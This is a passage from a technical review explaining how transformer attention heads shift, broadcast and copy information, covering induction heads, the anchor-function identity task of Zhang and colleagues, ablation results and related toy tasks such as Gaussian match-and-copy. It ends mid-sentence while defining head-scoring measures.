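# Shift and copy operations in transformer attention: what toy tasks and pretrained language models show

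## What shifting, broadcasting and copying mean in a transformer

The transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, treats a text as a row of positions. Components called attention heads carry information from one position to another. Shifting and broadcasting are two of the simplest operations a head can perform. In a shift, every position receives information from the position a fixed number of places earlier, most often the one just before it. In a broadcast, many positions receive information from the same position. In *Anchor function*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) identified both operations in a small transformer they had trained on an artificial task, and they reported similar attention patterns in Llama, a full-sized language model. Much of the later work concerns how significant that similarity is.

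### From tokens to the output of a head

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token occupies one position, and a lookup table turns it into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through the model's layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so the earlier contents remain unless a layer cancels them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the "residual stream". After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into one score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the model's probabilities for the next token.

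A standard transformer layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part processes each position separately, with the same weights everywhere, so only the attention heads can move information between positions. In the original transformer (*Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani et al., 2017), each attention layer has eight heads, and one large matrix combines their stacked outputs. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is the same as giving each head its own output matrix and adding up the results, so it makes sense to study one head at a time.

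Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$. A head has four learned matrices, and it uses three of them to compute a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$ at every position. The query at position $i$ meets the key at position $j$ in a dot product, which yields a score. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and the head adds up the values in those proportions:

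$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad h_i = W_O \sum_j P_{ij}\, v_j .$$

The attention pattern $P$ is a table of weights with one row for each query position and one column for each key position. The head adds $h_i$ to the residual stream at position $i$. Each key has $d_k$ entries. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because the dot product of two random vectors with unit-variance entries has variance $d_k$. They suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradient is almost zero, which would slow learning.

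The remaining term, $M$, is the causal mask. It equals 0 where $j \le i$ and $-\infty$ where $j > i$, and since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, no position can read from a later one. Without the mask, a model being trained to predict the next token could read that token directly from the input.

*Introduction to Transformers* (2023), a primer on the architecture, shows the combined effect of the mask and the softmax in an example with four positions. The mask lets the first position attend only to itself, so its weight is 1 whatever its score, which here is 2. The second position has scores of 0 and 0.9, which become weights of 0.29 and 0.71. The fourth has scores of 0.3, 1, 0.3 and 3, and about 0.79 of its weight goes to itself. Each row of weights sums to one whatever the scores, so a head must always attend to something.

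### Where a head reads and what it passes on

The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ affect only the pattern. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ affect only what travels along it. Multiplying each pair together makes this plain:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M_{ij}, \qquad h_i = \sum_j P_{ij}\,(W_O W_V)\, x_j .$$

Elhage and colleagues call the two halves the query-key circuit and the output-value circuit. The pattern $P$ mixes vectors across positions, using the same weights for every component, while $W_O W_V$ applies the same transformation to the vector at every position. They justify treating the halves separately with a thought experiment in which a model made only of attention layers is run once to save its patterns, then run again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens (setting aside the normalisation steps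 between layers), so all the nonlinearity in the first run came from computing the patterns.

Two heads can therefore have identical attention patterns and do different things. One might transmit the identity of the token it attends to, another only whether that token is plural, and a third almost no information.

### Shift and broadcast as matrices

Take the four-token sequence A B C D, and suppose for the moment that $W_O W_V$ passes every vector on unchanged. A shift by one place and a broadcast from position two then have these patterns:

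$$P_{\text{shift}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P_{\text{broadcast}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The shift matrix has ones just below the diagonal and turns A B C D into A A B C. The broadcast matrix has ones down the second column and turns A B C D into A B B B. In both, the top row has its one in the first column, because the first position has no predecessor and the mask blocks attention to later positions.

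Some theoretical work uses a slightly different shift. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the causal mask and joins the end of the sequence to its beginning, so the first position reads the last one and the output is D A B C. The other rows are the same.

These strings describe the head's output, which is added to what each position already holds. After a shift, the second position holds B together with something derived from A. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues, 2026) uses a simplified transformer that concatenates vectors where an ordinary one would add them, which makes it easier to see what each position holds. With $k$ shift heads, at distances 1 to $k$, position $i$ holds its own token and the $k$ tokens before it, $(x_i, x_{i-1}, \dots, x_{i-k})$.

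Their construction also shows how near a real softmax can come to a matrix of ones and zeros. Each shift head gives a score of $\delta$ to the position at the right distance and 0 to all others, whatever the tokens are. At a position with $n$ permitted keys, the weight on the right one is therefore

$$\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta} + n - 1}.$$

With $\delta = 5$, the highest-scoring key gets an attention weight of 0.94 when there are 10 keys but only 0.13 when there are 1,000. Raising $\delta$ to 10 increases the weight for 1,000 keys to 0.96. A shift head therefore needs a large score gap to stay sharp over a long text, and its shift becomes exact only in the limit as $\delta \to \infty$.

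A pure shift depends only on position, so its attention pattern is the same for every text. The attention scores must therefore depend on position, for example through rotary position encoding. A broadcast usually depends on content as well, because the position of the relevant token determines which column of the attention matrix fills up.

Heads in successive layers can also chain shifts. If a head in one layer shifts by one position and a head in the next layer shifts the result by one more, the combined pattern is the product $P_{\text{shift}} P_{\text{shift}}$, which turns A B C D into A A A B. Elhage and colleagues call such a product a virtual attention head. They often saw heads that attend one token back but not heads that attend two back, and they speculate that chaining may already provide any useful information about the token two places back. However, virtual heads contributed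 little in the two-layer model they examined closely. They also note that a sum of shifts at different distances, each with its own weight matrix, is exactly a convolution, the operation central to many image-recognition networks.

A full column in the attention pattern marks an attention sink, but whether the head is also broadcasting depends on the value vector at that position. Many heads send most of their weight to one position whose value vector is close to zero, so they move almost nothing. Elhage and colleagues therefore plot each weight multiplied by the length of the value vector, $P_{ij}\lVert v_j \rVert$, to measure how much is moved.

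### From pictures of patterns to circuits

Researchers saw both patterns in attention heat maps well before they had this account of them. A shift appears as a stripe parallel to the diagonal, and heavy attention to one position appears as a vertical stripe. Most of these observations date from 2019 and come from translation encoders and BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words. Neither has a causal mask, so their heads can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, found diagonal stripes in translation encoders, mostly in the first layer, with some heads attending one or even two positions back. They also found rows of vertical bars, which they named balustrades, in about two thirds of the heads. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, called a head "positional" if its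 largest weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time, in practice an adjacent one. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) scored such heads by their average weight on the previous token. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that four of BERT's 144 heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five put more than half on the next. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, sorted BERT's attention maps into five classes, including "diagonal" and "vertical".

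A heat map shows only the query-key half of a head. Mareček and Rosa warned that attending to a position does not mean receiving the word there, because the vector at that position already mixes in other words and the feed-forward layer may later use only some of what arrives. Clark and colleagues found that more than half of the attention in BERT's layers 6 to 10 went to a separator token, yet changing the amount barely affected the model's output. They guessed that the heads were effectively doing nothing.

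Two papers from the AI company Anthropic revealed the other half. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues read the output-value circuits of small attention-only models directly from the weights. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked one kind of circuit through the training of 34 transformers of various sizes. For the large models, much of their evidence about what the circuit contributes was correlational.

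### Three meanings of "copy"

The literature uses "copy" for three different things, so it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another.

In some papers, "copying" means the shift pattern itself. The "copy head" of Lavie and colleagues solves the task of outputting A at the position after A, which is a shift by one. The "copying heads" of D'Angelo and colleagues each read from a fixed distance, regardless of content.

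Elhage and colleagues use the word for a property of the output-value circuit. Follow a token from its embedding through the head to the logits, and the result is a matrix with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$C = W_U W_O W_V W_E .$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding table and $W_U$ is the final matrix that produces the logits. The entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is how much attending to token $b$ raises the logit of token $a$. A head copies if attending to a token makes the model more likely to output that same token, regardless of the token's position. In one-layer models, copying heads attend to any earlier token that could plausibly come next, at any distance.

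*To See the Unseen* (2026) uses "copy attention head" in the same sense. Its heads are designed to output the embedding of the attended token rather than a learned transformation of it. If the embeddings are nearly orthogonal and of equal length, sharp attention to a token raises that token's probability.

Measuring this kind of copying turns out to be awkward. Elhage and colleagues look at the eigenvalues of $C$. A positive eigenvalue belongs to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits, and a random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. By that measure 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying, which agreed with what they saw when they read through the weights. But the test can fail. The matrix

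$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has the eigenvalues 1 and 2, both positive, and yet its first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues concede the point and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying "on average".

The third use of "copying" refers to a whole behaviour. Olsson and colleagues use "sequence copying" to mean that if A followed by B appeared earlier in the input, the model predicts B when A appears again. This takes at least two heads, only one of which copies in the sense of Elhage and colleagues.

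From here on, "copying" means passing on the identity of the attended token so that the model becomes more likely to output it, as Elhage and colleagues defined it. "Shift" refers to the positional pattern, even where its discoverers call it a copy, and "induction" refers to the whole behaviour.

### How two heads make an induction head

Suppose the text so far is A B C A. If the text repeats itself, the next token is B. To predict this, a head at position four has to find position two. It has to identify that position by the A before it, because nothing about the token B itself marks it as the one to look for. An earlier layer's shift provides position two with the information that the previous token was A.

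| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Added by the previous-token head | A | A | B | C |
| Does the added token match the query, A? | (edge case) | yes | no | no |

In the first layer, a previous-token head adds to each position a record of the token before it. In the second layer, another head forms its query at position four from the current token, A, and its keys from those records. The best match is at position two, so the head attends there and, because its output-value circuit copies, raises the logit of B, the token at that position. Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition, since the output of the first enters the keys of the second. The previous-token head also passes on a token's identity, but the second head uses it in its keys. The previous-token head need not make the model more likely to output that token,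 so a head can be a perfect shift head without copying.

The first column of the table causes a problem because position one has no predecessor. The shift gives it its own token, which is A in this example. If we took the table literally, the second head would split its attention between positions one and two. D'Angelo and colleagues avoid this by giving a strongly negative score to positions that lack a full set of predecessors. In the models of Elhage and colleagues, every text begins with a special start token, which the induction head also attends to when it finds no match.

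In the simplest version of the construction by D'Angelo and colleagues, a match adds $\beta$ to the score. With position one excluded, three positions remain and one of them matches, so the predicted probability of B is $e^{\beta}/(e^{\beta}+2)$, which is 0.58 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 for $\beta = 5$. The rest is split equally between A and C. If A had occurred several times before, with different successors, the head would spread its weight over all of them, and for large $\beta$ the predicted probability of each token would be the share of times it had followed A.

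The arrangement needs two layers. In a one-layer model every key comes from the token at its own position, so no key contains a record of what came before, and accordingly Olsson and colleagues note that induction heads do not occur in one-layer models. (In models that keep position information in the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues describe a second route to the same behaviour, which works with the addresses of tokens.)

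Elhage and colleagues checked how closely a trained two-layer model follows this recipe. They tested its induction heads on random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which word usually follows another doesn't help, and the heads still found the right positions. The weights also fit the recipe, since every induction head had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying tokens. The first-layer head was less precise than the one in the table, attending mainly to the previous token but also somewhat to the current one and the one two places back. Elhage and colleagues later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of which heads feed which. The corrected diagram kept the link to the previous-token head, but it also showed that two of the induction heads use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

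## The toy task that named shift and broadcast

Researchers studying a language model rarely know the exact rule it should learn from a text, or whether a test sentence was already in its training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore designed artificial tasks whose rules they knew completely and that a small model could learn on a university's budget. They compare these tasks to the mice used in diabetes research.

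They call the tasks anchor functions. In each one, a token called the anchor determines what the model should do with another token, the key item. In "product of 1, 16, 17", the word "product" is the anchor and the three numbers are key items. (Key items are tokens in the text, unrelated to the key vectors of an attention head.) The preprint appeared in January 2024, and the ICLR machine learning conference lists a short version, *Anchor Function for Studying Language Models*. Zhang and colleagues describe their data more fully in a revised version, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning* in 2026.

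### The identity task

Shift and broadcast come from the simplest anchor function, the identity task. The input is a row of nine numbers. The number 3, which is the anchor, appears exactly once among the first eight, and the right answer is whatever number comes next:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_9) = x_{i+1}, \quad \text{where } x_i = 3 .$$

For the input 12, 33, 14, 3, 42, 22, 32, 20, 28, the answer is 42. A similar task in ordinary language is to read "He is from China, his name is Mike, he likes reading" and output "Mike", with "name is" as the anchor. The numbers are arbitrary symbols from a vocabulary of 200. According to the journal version, the tokens other than the anchor are drawn at random from 20 to 99. Training scores only the model's output at position nine, the last in the sequence, so the model has to find the answer and move it there.

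A model could pass a careless test from memory. If it had often seen 60 as the key item at position six, it could give the right answer for another such sequence without having learned the general rule. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by keeping certain pairs of value and position out of the training data. For a key item $x$ at position $i$,

$$\text{training: } x \bmod 8 \neq i-2, \qquad \text{test: } x \bmod 8 = i-2 .$$

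At position six, the test values are the ten numbers that leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 8, such as 52, 60 and 68. During training, the model may see 60 after the anchor at any position except position six. Reserving a whole range of numbers for the test, such as everything above 80, would not have worked because the model would not have been trained to produce those answers.

This split tests only whether the model can apply the rule at a new position. Zhang and colleagues anticipate the objection that a network might pass by learning to ignore position, without learning what the anchor means. In a further task, they used ten anchors, where anchor $a$ means "add $a$ to the key item", and withheld a block of eight values for each anchor. The model still handled the withheld values for most anchors, but it did worse on anchors 1, 2 and 10, perhaps because their answers were rarer in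 the training data. Later work, including *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions* (2024) and *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025), uses two adjacent anchors whose operations the model must combine. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) still separates its test data similarly, by value and position.

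### Three kinds of network

Zhang and colleagues trained three kinds of network on the identity task, with up to 2,600 training sequences and ten random seeds for each setting. The transformer had four layers with four heads each and 5.6 million parameters. The LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and carries a memory forward, had 5.3 million parameters. The fully connected network, which takes in all nine tokens at once, had 416 million. The transformer needed about 600 training sequences to generalise well, and the LSTM needed about 2,200. The fully connected network failed to generalise.

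Six hundred sequences is very few, because the training rule permits 560 pairs of value and position. That is barely more than one example per pair, and if the pairs are drawn at random, about a third of them never appear.

The fully connected network fails because it has separate weights for every position, so what it learns about a 60 at position four does not carry over to position six. A transformer applies the same matrices at every position. In the journal version, Zhang and colleagues also cite *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot*, in which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024) studied a task where the network receives $T$ tokens and a list of $q$ positions and must output the average of the tokens at those positions. They proved that a one-layer transformer learns this by gradient descent with a width of order $d + q \log T$, where $d$ is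 the size of a token vector, while any fully connected network needs at least on the order of $Td$ neurons in its first layer.

That proof applies only loosely to the experiment. The input in Wang and colleagues' task lists the positions, so the network has no anchor to search for. The proof also concerns how wide a network must be, and one with 416 million parameters is probably wide enough for nine tokens.

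The comparison with the LSTM is less reliable. All the networks used the same learning-rate schedule, which may have suited some better than others. The appendix also lists the LSTM's hidden size as 4, which is hard to reconcile with 5.3 million parameters. A carefully tuned LSTM might need far fewer than 2,200 examples.

### One sequence through two layers

To find out how a transformer solves the task, Zhang and colleagues examined a smaller model with two layers and one attention pattern in each. They analysed inputs with the anchor at position five and the key item at position six, as in the sequence below. The right answer is 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, so this is a test sequence.

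| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 47 | 25 | 81 | 33 | **3** | **60** | 34 | 90 | 71 |
| Layer 1 head adds | 47 | 47 | 25 | 81 | 33 | **3** | 60 | 34 | 90 |
| Layer 2 head reads from | mix | mix | mix | mix | mix | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In layer one, every position attends to the one before it. The residual connection preserves each position's own token, so position six now holds its own 60 and a 3 from position five. Zhang and colleagues call this step fusing the anchor and the key item. Position five also holds the 3, as its own token. The head's value and output matrices transform what they copy, so the 3 at position six can be represented differently from the 3 at position five.

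The feed-forward part of layer one then makes position six stand out. Zhang and colleagues measured the angles between the vectors at the nine positions at six stages of this computation. At the input to the feed-forward part, position six was not clearly distinct from the rest. By the end, the vectors at the other eight positions were almost parallel, and the vector at position six was nearly orthogonal to them. The feed-forward part had thus erased most of the differences between 47, 25, 81 and the other irrelevant tokens. A further test linked the separation of position six to the shift. When the researchers fed in the original vectors without the head's output, the result for position six lay close to the others, and adding the head's output moved it away.

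In layer two, positions six to nine attend to position six. The causal mask prevents positions one to five from reading it, so they receive mixtures of earlier positions, which play no part in the answer. Let $a$ be the vector that the eight ordinary positions roughly share after layer one, and $b$ the vector at position six. After the second head, position nine holds

$$x_9' = \text{LayerNorm}(a + W_O W_V\, b) .$$

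Zhang and colleagues found that $a$ on its own makes the numbers from 20 to 100 more likely than other tokens, all by about the same amount. It restricts the answer to the right range, and $b$ supplies the 60.

The arrangement resembles the two-head induction circuit, but an induction head uses the current token as its search term, so the predecessor it searches for can vary. In the identity task the predecessor is always 3, so the model can store it in its weights.

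### How queries and keys produce the two patterns

The first-layer pattern depends almost entirely on position. Zhang and colleagues computed it from the position vectors alone, then from the token vectors alone, and concluded that the position vectors mainly determine its structure. The query at position $i$ points in nearly the same direction as the key at position $i-1$, so their dot product is large. (The appendix gives $i+1$, which the mask would block, so this is probably a slip.)

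Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are likely to be almost orthogonal. The queries and keys here have 64 entries, so the cosine of the angle between two random ones is typically around $1/\sqrt{64} = 0.125$. An untrained query therefore matches no key especially well, and training can align it with the key one place back while leaving the other scores low. The model learns its position vectors from nine-token inputs, so it has no trained vector for a tenth position, and the shift might not continue there.

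The second-layer pattern depends on content, since position six is special only because a 3 precedes it. After the feed-forward part, there are roughly two directions left in the residual stream, and so only two kinds of query. Call the query $\alpha$ at an ordinary position and $\beta$ at position six. Zhang and colleagues found that the keys point roughly the opposite way, $-\alpha$ and $-\beta$. The scores in the last row of the pattern are then

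$$s_{9j} \approx -\frac{\lVert \alpha \rVert^2}{\sqrt{d_k}} \;\; (j \neq 6), \qquad s_{96} \approx -\frac{\alpha^\top \beta}{\sqrt{d_k}} .$$

Position six wins if $\alpha^\top\beta < \lVert\alpha\rVert^2$. This always holds if $\alpha$ is longer than $\beta$, because a dot product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, and Zhang and colleagues list that as one of their two conditions. (The other, $\alpha^\top\beta > 0$, helps position six attend to itself, which the output at position nine does not require.)

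Suppose that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are orthogonal and that $\lVert\alpha\rVert^2/\sqrt{d_k} = 8$. The eight ordinary positions then have a score of −8 and position six has a score of 0, which gives it a weight of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 8e^{-8}} \approx 0.997 .$$

So the head picks out position six by giving every other position a very low score. At position five, all the permitted keys score −8, so in this idealised version the head attends to them equally. The main text describes the geometry a little differently, with the query and key at position six pointing the same way, but this makes little difference to the last row as long as $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly orthogonal.

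The same calculation explains the vertical stripe in the pattern. The training loss depends only on position nine, so training does not directly reward positions seven and eight for reading the answer. They read it because their queries are almost the same as the query at position nine. The broadcast to several positions is therefore partly a by-product of how this model fetches the answer at position nine.

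Extra heads do not necessarily perform new functions. Zhang and colleagues found that in a model with four layers and twelve heads per layer, the heads in the second layer all broadcast in very similar ways. They relate this to "condensation", the tendency of neurons in the same layer to become alike during training when the initial weights are small.

### Testing the explanation

The account so far rests mostly on measurements of a trained model. Zhang and colleagues also intervened directly by replacing the first-layer attention pattern with an exact shift matrix. The predictions remained correct. The small weights that the real head gives to other positions are therefore unnecessary, and a pure shift supplies everything the rest of the model needs from that head. (In their matrix the first row is all zeros, which no softmax could produce, but position one never holds the key item.)

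A one-layer model could not generalise at all, for the same reason that induction heads need an earlier layer. Without a layer that first combines neighbouring tokens, position six contains no information about whether it follows an anchor. The last position can find the 3, but it receives only information about the 3 itself. Once the researchers shifted the value vectors by hand, a one-layer model fitted the task easily. For instance, if the position of the 3 holds its right-hand neighbour's value, a head that finds the 3 receives the answer directly.

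This failure to generalise does not prove that the task is impossible. With only nine tokens, a single head could in principle gather all of them, labelled by position, and leave the feed-forward part to look up the answer. But the feed-forward part would then have to do the same job as the fully connected network, which could not generalise either. For the related induction task, *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one.

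The most informative experiment changes the task and leaves the architecture alone. Zhang and colleagues trained a model with two layers of two heads on sequences with one of two anchors. After a 3, the answer is the next token, as before. After a 4, it is the token two places on:

$$(\dots, 3, x, \dots) \to x, \qquad (\dots, 4, *, x, \dots) \to x .$$

One first-layer head learned to shift by one place and the other by two. Both patterns stayed the same for every test sequence, whichever anchor it contained. The second-layer heads broadcast from the key item. For anchors at the same position, their vertical stripe is therefore one column further right when the anchor is 4 than when it is 3.

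This is good evidence that the distances in the training data determine the distances of the shifts. It is also relevant to the scarcity of two-back heads in the models of Elhage and colleagues, because it shows that a small transformer can learn such a head when it helps with the task. This model has only one layer before the broadcast, so it cannot build a two-place shift by chaining two one-place shifts.

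The two-anchor model also has to distinguish which head copied which anchor. In the sequence 4, 52, 67, the one-place head copies the 4 to the position of the 52, and the two-place head copies it to the position of the 67, but only the 67 is the answer. Since each head has its own value and output matrices, the two heads can encode the same 4 differently, and a later layer can respond to one encoding and ignore the other.

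### Removing components

To test how much of a transformer the task requires, Zhang and colleagues removed various parts of the two-layer model and trained each reduced version from scratch with five random seeds. The parts were the residual connections, the linear map after attention ($W_O$ above), layer normalisation, the feed-forward part, the final projection to the vocabulary and the causal mask.

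| Parts that remain, besides attention | Result over five runs |
|---|---|
| All | 100% accuracy in training and test |
| All except the feed-forward part | 100% in training, slight variation in test |
| $W_O$, final projection and mask | Very poor generalisation in every run |
| None | Sometimes 100% in test, but with large variation |

The second row is surprising because, in the analysis above, the feed-forward part makes position six stand out. A model trained without it must mark the key item in some other way, and it mostly succeeds. Each version was trained separately, so these experiments show what a network needs in order to learn the task, not what would happen if someone removed the feed-forward part from the finished model.

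In the last two rows, adding three standard parts to the barest model makes it worse. If each part contributed a fixed amount to accuracy, at least one of the three would have to lower it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that there are many different mechanisms for learning an anchor function. They adjusted the sizes of the vectors to keep the number of parameters roughly equal, so not every difference between runs comes only from which parts are present.

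They then worked out how the barest model solves the task. With one row of $X$ for each position, its output is

$$X^{\text{out}} = P^{(2)} P^{(1)} X\, W_V^{(1)} W_V^{(2)} ,$$

where $P^{(1)}$ and $P^{(2)}$ are the two attention patterns. The formula looks linear in $X$, but both patterns depend on the input. In the first layer, the anchor's position reads the key item and every other position reads the anchor. If we write only the token whose information each position holds, the example sequence develops as follows.

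| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 47 | 25 | 81 | 33 | 3 | 60 | 34 | 90 | 71 |
| After layer 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 60 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| After layer 2 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The second layer only has to find the one position that differs from the rest and broadcast its vector. The product $W_V^{(1)} W_V^{(2)}$ then turns that vector into scores for the answer.

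Zhang and colleagues describe the first layer as a combination of shift and broadcast, but "shift" has a looser meaning here than before. In the full model, every position attends to the one before it, whatever the text. In this layer, only one position attends to its neighbour, the anchor's location determines which position that is, and information moves from right to left instead of left to right.

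That direction may explain why the version with only $W_O$, the projection and the mask did poorly. A causal mask prevents position five from reading position six, which rules out the barest model's solution. The full model's solution needs a residual connection to keep the 60 in place while the 3 arrives, and this version has none. This explanation is a conjecture, and Zhang and colleagues list the effect among their open questions.

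Other work also suggests that one behaviour can have several mechanisms. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks on Boolean functions and kept them small enough to enumerate every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms that passed the same causal tests. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares language models that share a design and training recipe and differ only in their random seed. The researchers looked for the smallest set of heads that carried the information needed to identify a sentence's indirect object. Under a strict criterion, some models needed two heads and others three. A detailed analysis of one trained transformer therefore describes one solution, and a different run might arrive at another.

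### What the design can establish

The identity task shows that a shift followed by a broadcast is enough to carry out its rule. It can show this because the rule is known exactly and the test pairs are absent from training. The matrix replacement gives direct evidence for the shift, and the two-anchor experiment shows that the shift distance depends on the data.

The task encourages a model to learn a shift because the answer always comes exactly one place after the anchor. Zhang and colleagues note that the attention heads learn this fixed distance. It is unclear whether a model would develop a shift without this encouragement. The distance varies in ordinary language. "His name is Mike" and "his name, as far as anyone at the office could tell, was Mike" have the same answer, but no single shift connects "name" to "Mike" in both. The task's design also creates much of the need for broadcasting,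 since one token holds the whole answer and the loss applies only at the end.

The other tokens in the task are also random, so a model gains nothing from learning which words tend to go together, as it would in real language. A previous-token head in a language model may serve many purposes, including recognizing common word pairs, but in the identity task its only use is to copy information about the anchor to the key item's position. Zhang and colleagues found similar stripes in attention maps from Llama 2, but the toy experiments alone cannot establish what the heads that produce them contribute.

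## What other toy tasks make small models learn

The identity task rewards a shift by one place, but other artificial tasks reward other operations. Even with the data and architecture fixed, the size of the initial weights can determine which operation a model learns. Whether a transformer learns to shift therefore depends on the task, the position encoding and the initial weights, as well as the architecture.

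### Matching without a fixed anchor

In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026) designed a task with no fixed anchor for the model to learn. Their motivating example is the text "Granny Susie comes tomorrow. I love Granny", which a language model could continue with "Susie" either from memory or by looking back. They replaced words with random vectors so that the model could only look back.

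Each example has a context of $T$ vectors with independent Gaussian entries, followed by a query $e$. The query is a noisy version of one context vector, at a random position $t_0$. The model must output a fixed linear function of the vector after that one:

$$e = C\,e_{t_0} + \xi, \qquad v = W\,e_{t_0+1} + \varepsilon .$$

Here $\xi$ and $\varepsilon$ are noise, and the matrix $C$ sets how closely the query resembles its match. Every example contains fresh vectors, so the model cannot memorise pairs and can identify the matching vector only by its resemblance to the query. In one typical setting, each vector has 16 entries and a correlation of 0.69 with its match. The dot product of the query with its match then averages 0.69, while its dot products with the other vectors average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.25, so the match usually, but not always, has the largest dot product.

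Gonon and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 and Llama 3, by default with two layers of nine heads, and scored every head in two ways. With the query at position $T+1$ and $P$ as the attention pattern,

$$\text{previous-token score} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=2}^{T+1} P_{t,\,t-1}, \qquad \text{induction score} = P_{T+1,\;t_0+1} .$$

The first score, the previous-token score, is the average weight on the preceding position. The second is the weight that the query gives to the vector after its match. A perfect head scores 1, but an untrained head still scores above 0 because it spreads its attention almost evenly. For $T = 8$, Gonon and colleagues' formulas give starting values of about 0.34 for the first score and 0.13 for the second. For $T = 1{,}024$, the previous-token score would start below 0.01. A previous-token score of 0.3 is therefore chance level on a very short input but strong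 evidence of a shift on a long one.

During training the loss stays flat, drops sharply and levels off again, and the previous-token and induction scores both rise during the drop. In the run that Gonon and colleagues examined most closely, every head still had negligible scores at step 120. By step 200, heads in the first layer had high previous-token scores and heads in the second had high induction scores. More than one first-layer head had learned the shift, since the average of all nine heads' attention patterns still had most of its weight just below the diagonal.

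The same thing happened in models with up to 32 layers, although the change came later and more gradually on harder versions of the task. One-layer models never solved the task, even though some of their heads began to develop one pattern or the other. This failure suggests that the task requires feeding the output of one kind of head into the other, because a one-layer model can contain either kind but cannot connect them in this way. The timing is weaker evidence, since both scores could rise as the loss falls as side effects of something else.

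The circuit also works on other data. Gonon and colleagues froze the inner layers of a trained model and retrained only its input and output maps on a task with handwritten characters. The model had to find the earlier copy of a character and output its label. It reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed to train from scratch. Architecture matters too, since recurrent and state-space networks of similar size ended with a much higher loss, even after 30 times as many training steps.

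Gonon and colleagues also proved a theorem about the matching step. If gradient descent drives the training loss to zero and some technical conditions hold, the gap between the correct position's score and the others keeps growing, and the attention weight on that position approaches 1. The model in the theorem has an exact previous-token head built in, so the proof explains how the second head's attention sharpens but not why the first head learns to shift.

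### When the distance depends on the token

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, built two tasks in which the model has to follow a path through the text. In the number task, letters come first and numbers follow. The path starts at the last token and goes back by as many places as that number indicates. It continues in the same way until it reaches a letter, which is the answer. A small example has seven tokens:

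| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | f | c | k | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Number leads to position | | | | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

From position seven the path goes to positions five, four and one, so the answer is f.

In the letter task, each token is a pair of symbols, and the second letter of one pair matches the first letter of an earlier pair. Following these matches traces a path that ends at a pair containing a number. In the sequence c5, f3, h1, gf, ac, bg, the path runs from bg to gf to f3. Reordering the first five pairs while keeping gf after f3 would still leave the path ending at f3. In the number task, moving the tokens usually changes the answer.

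The real inputs had 17 tokens and required one to four hops. For each task, Urrutia and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with one head per layer and rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to position. They then measured whether each head follows positions or symbols. Their method swaps the contents of two earlier positions and compares the attention of the last position before and after. Let $w = (P_i, P_j)$ be the two weights before the swap, $\bar w = (P_j, P_i)$ the same weights in reverse order, and $w'$ the weights after the swap. The scores are

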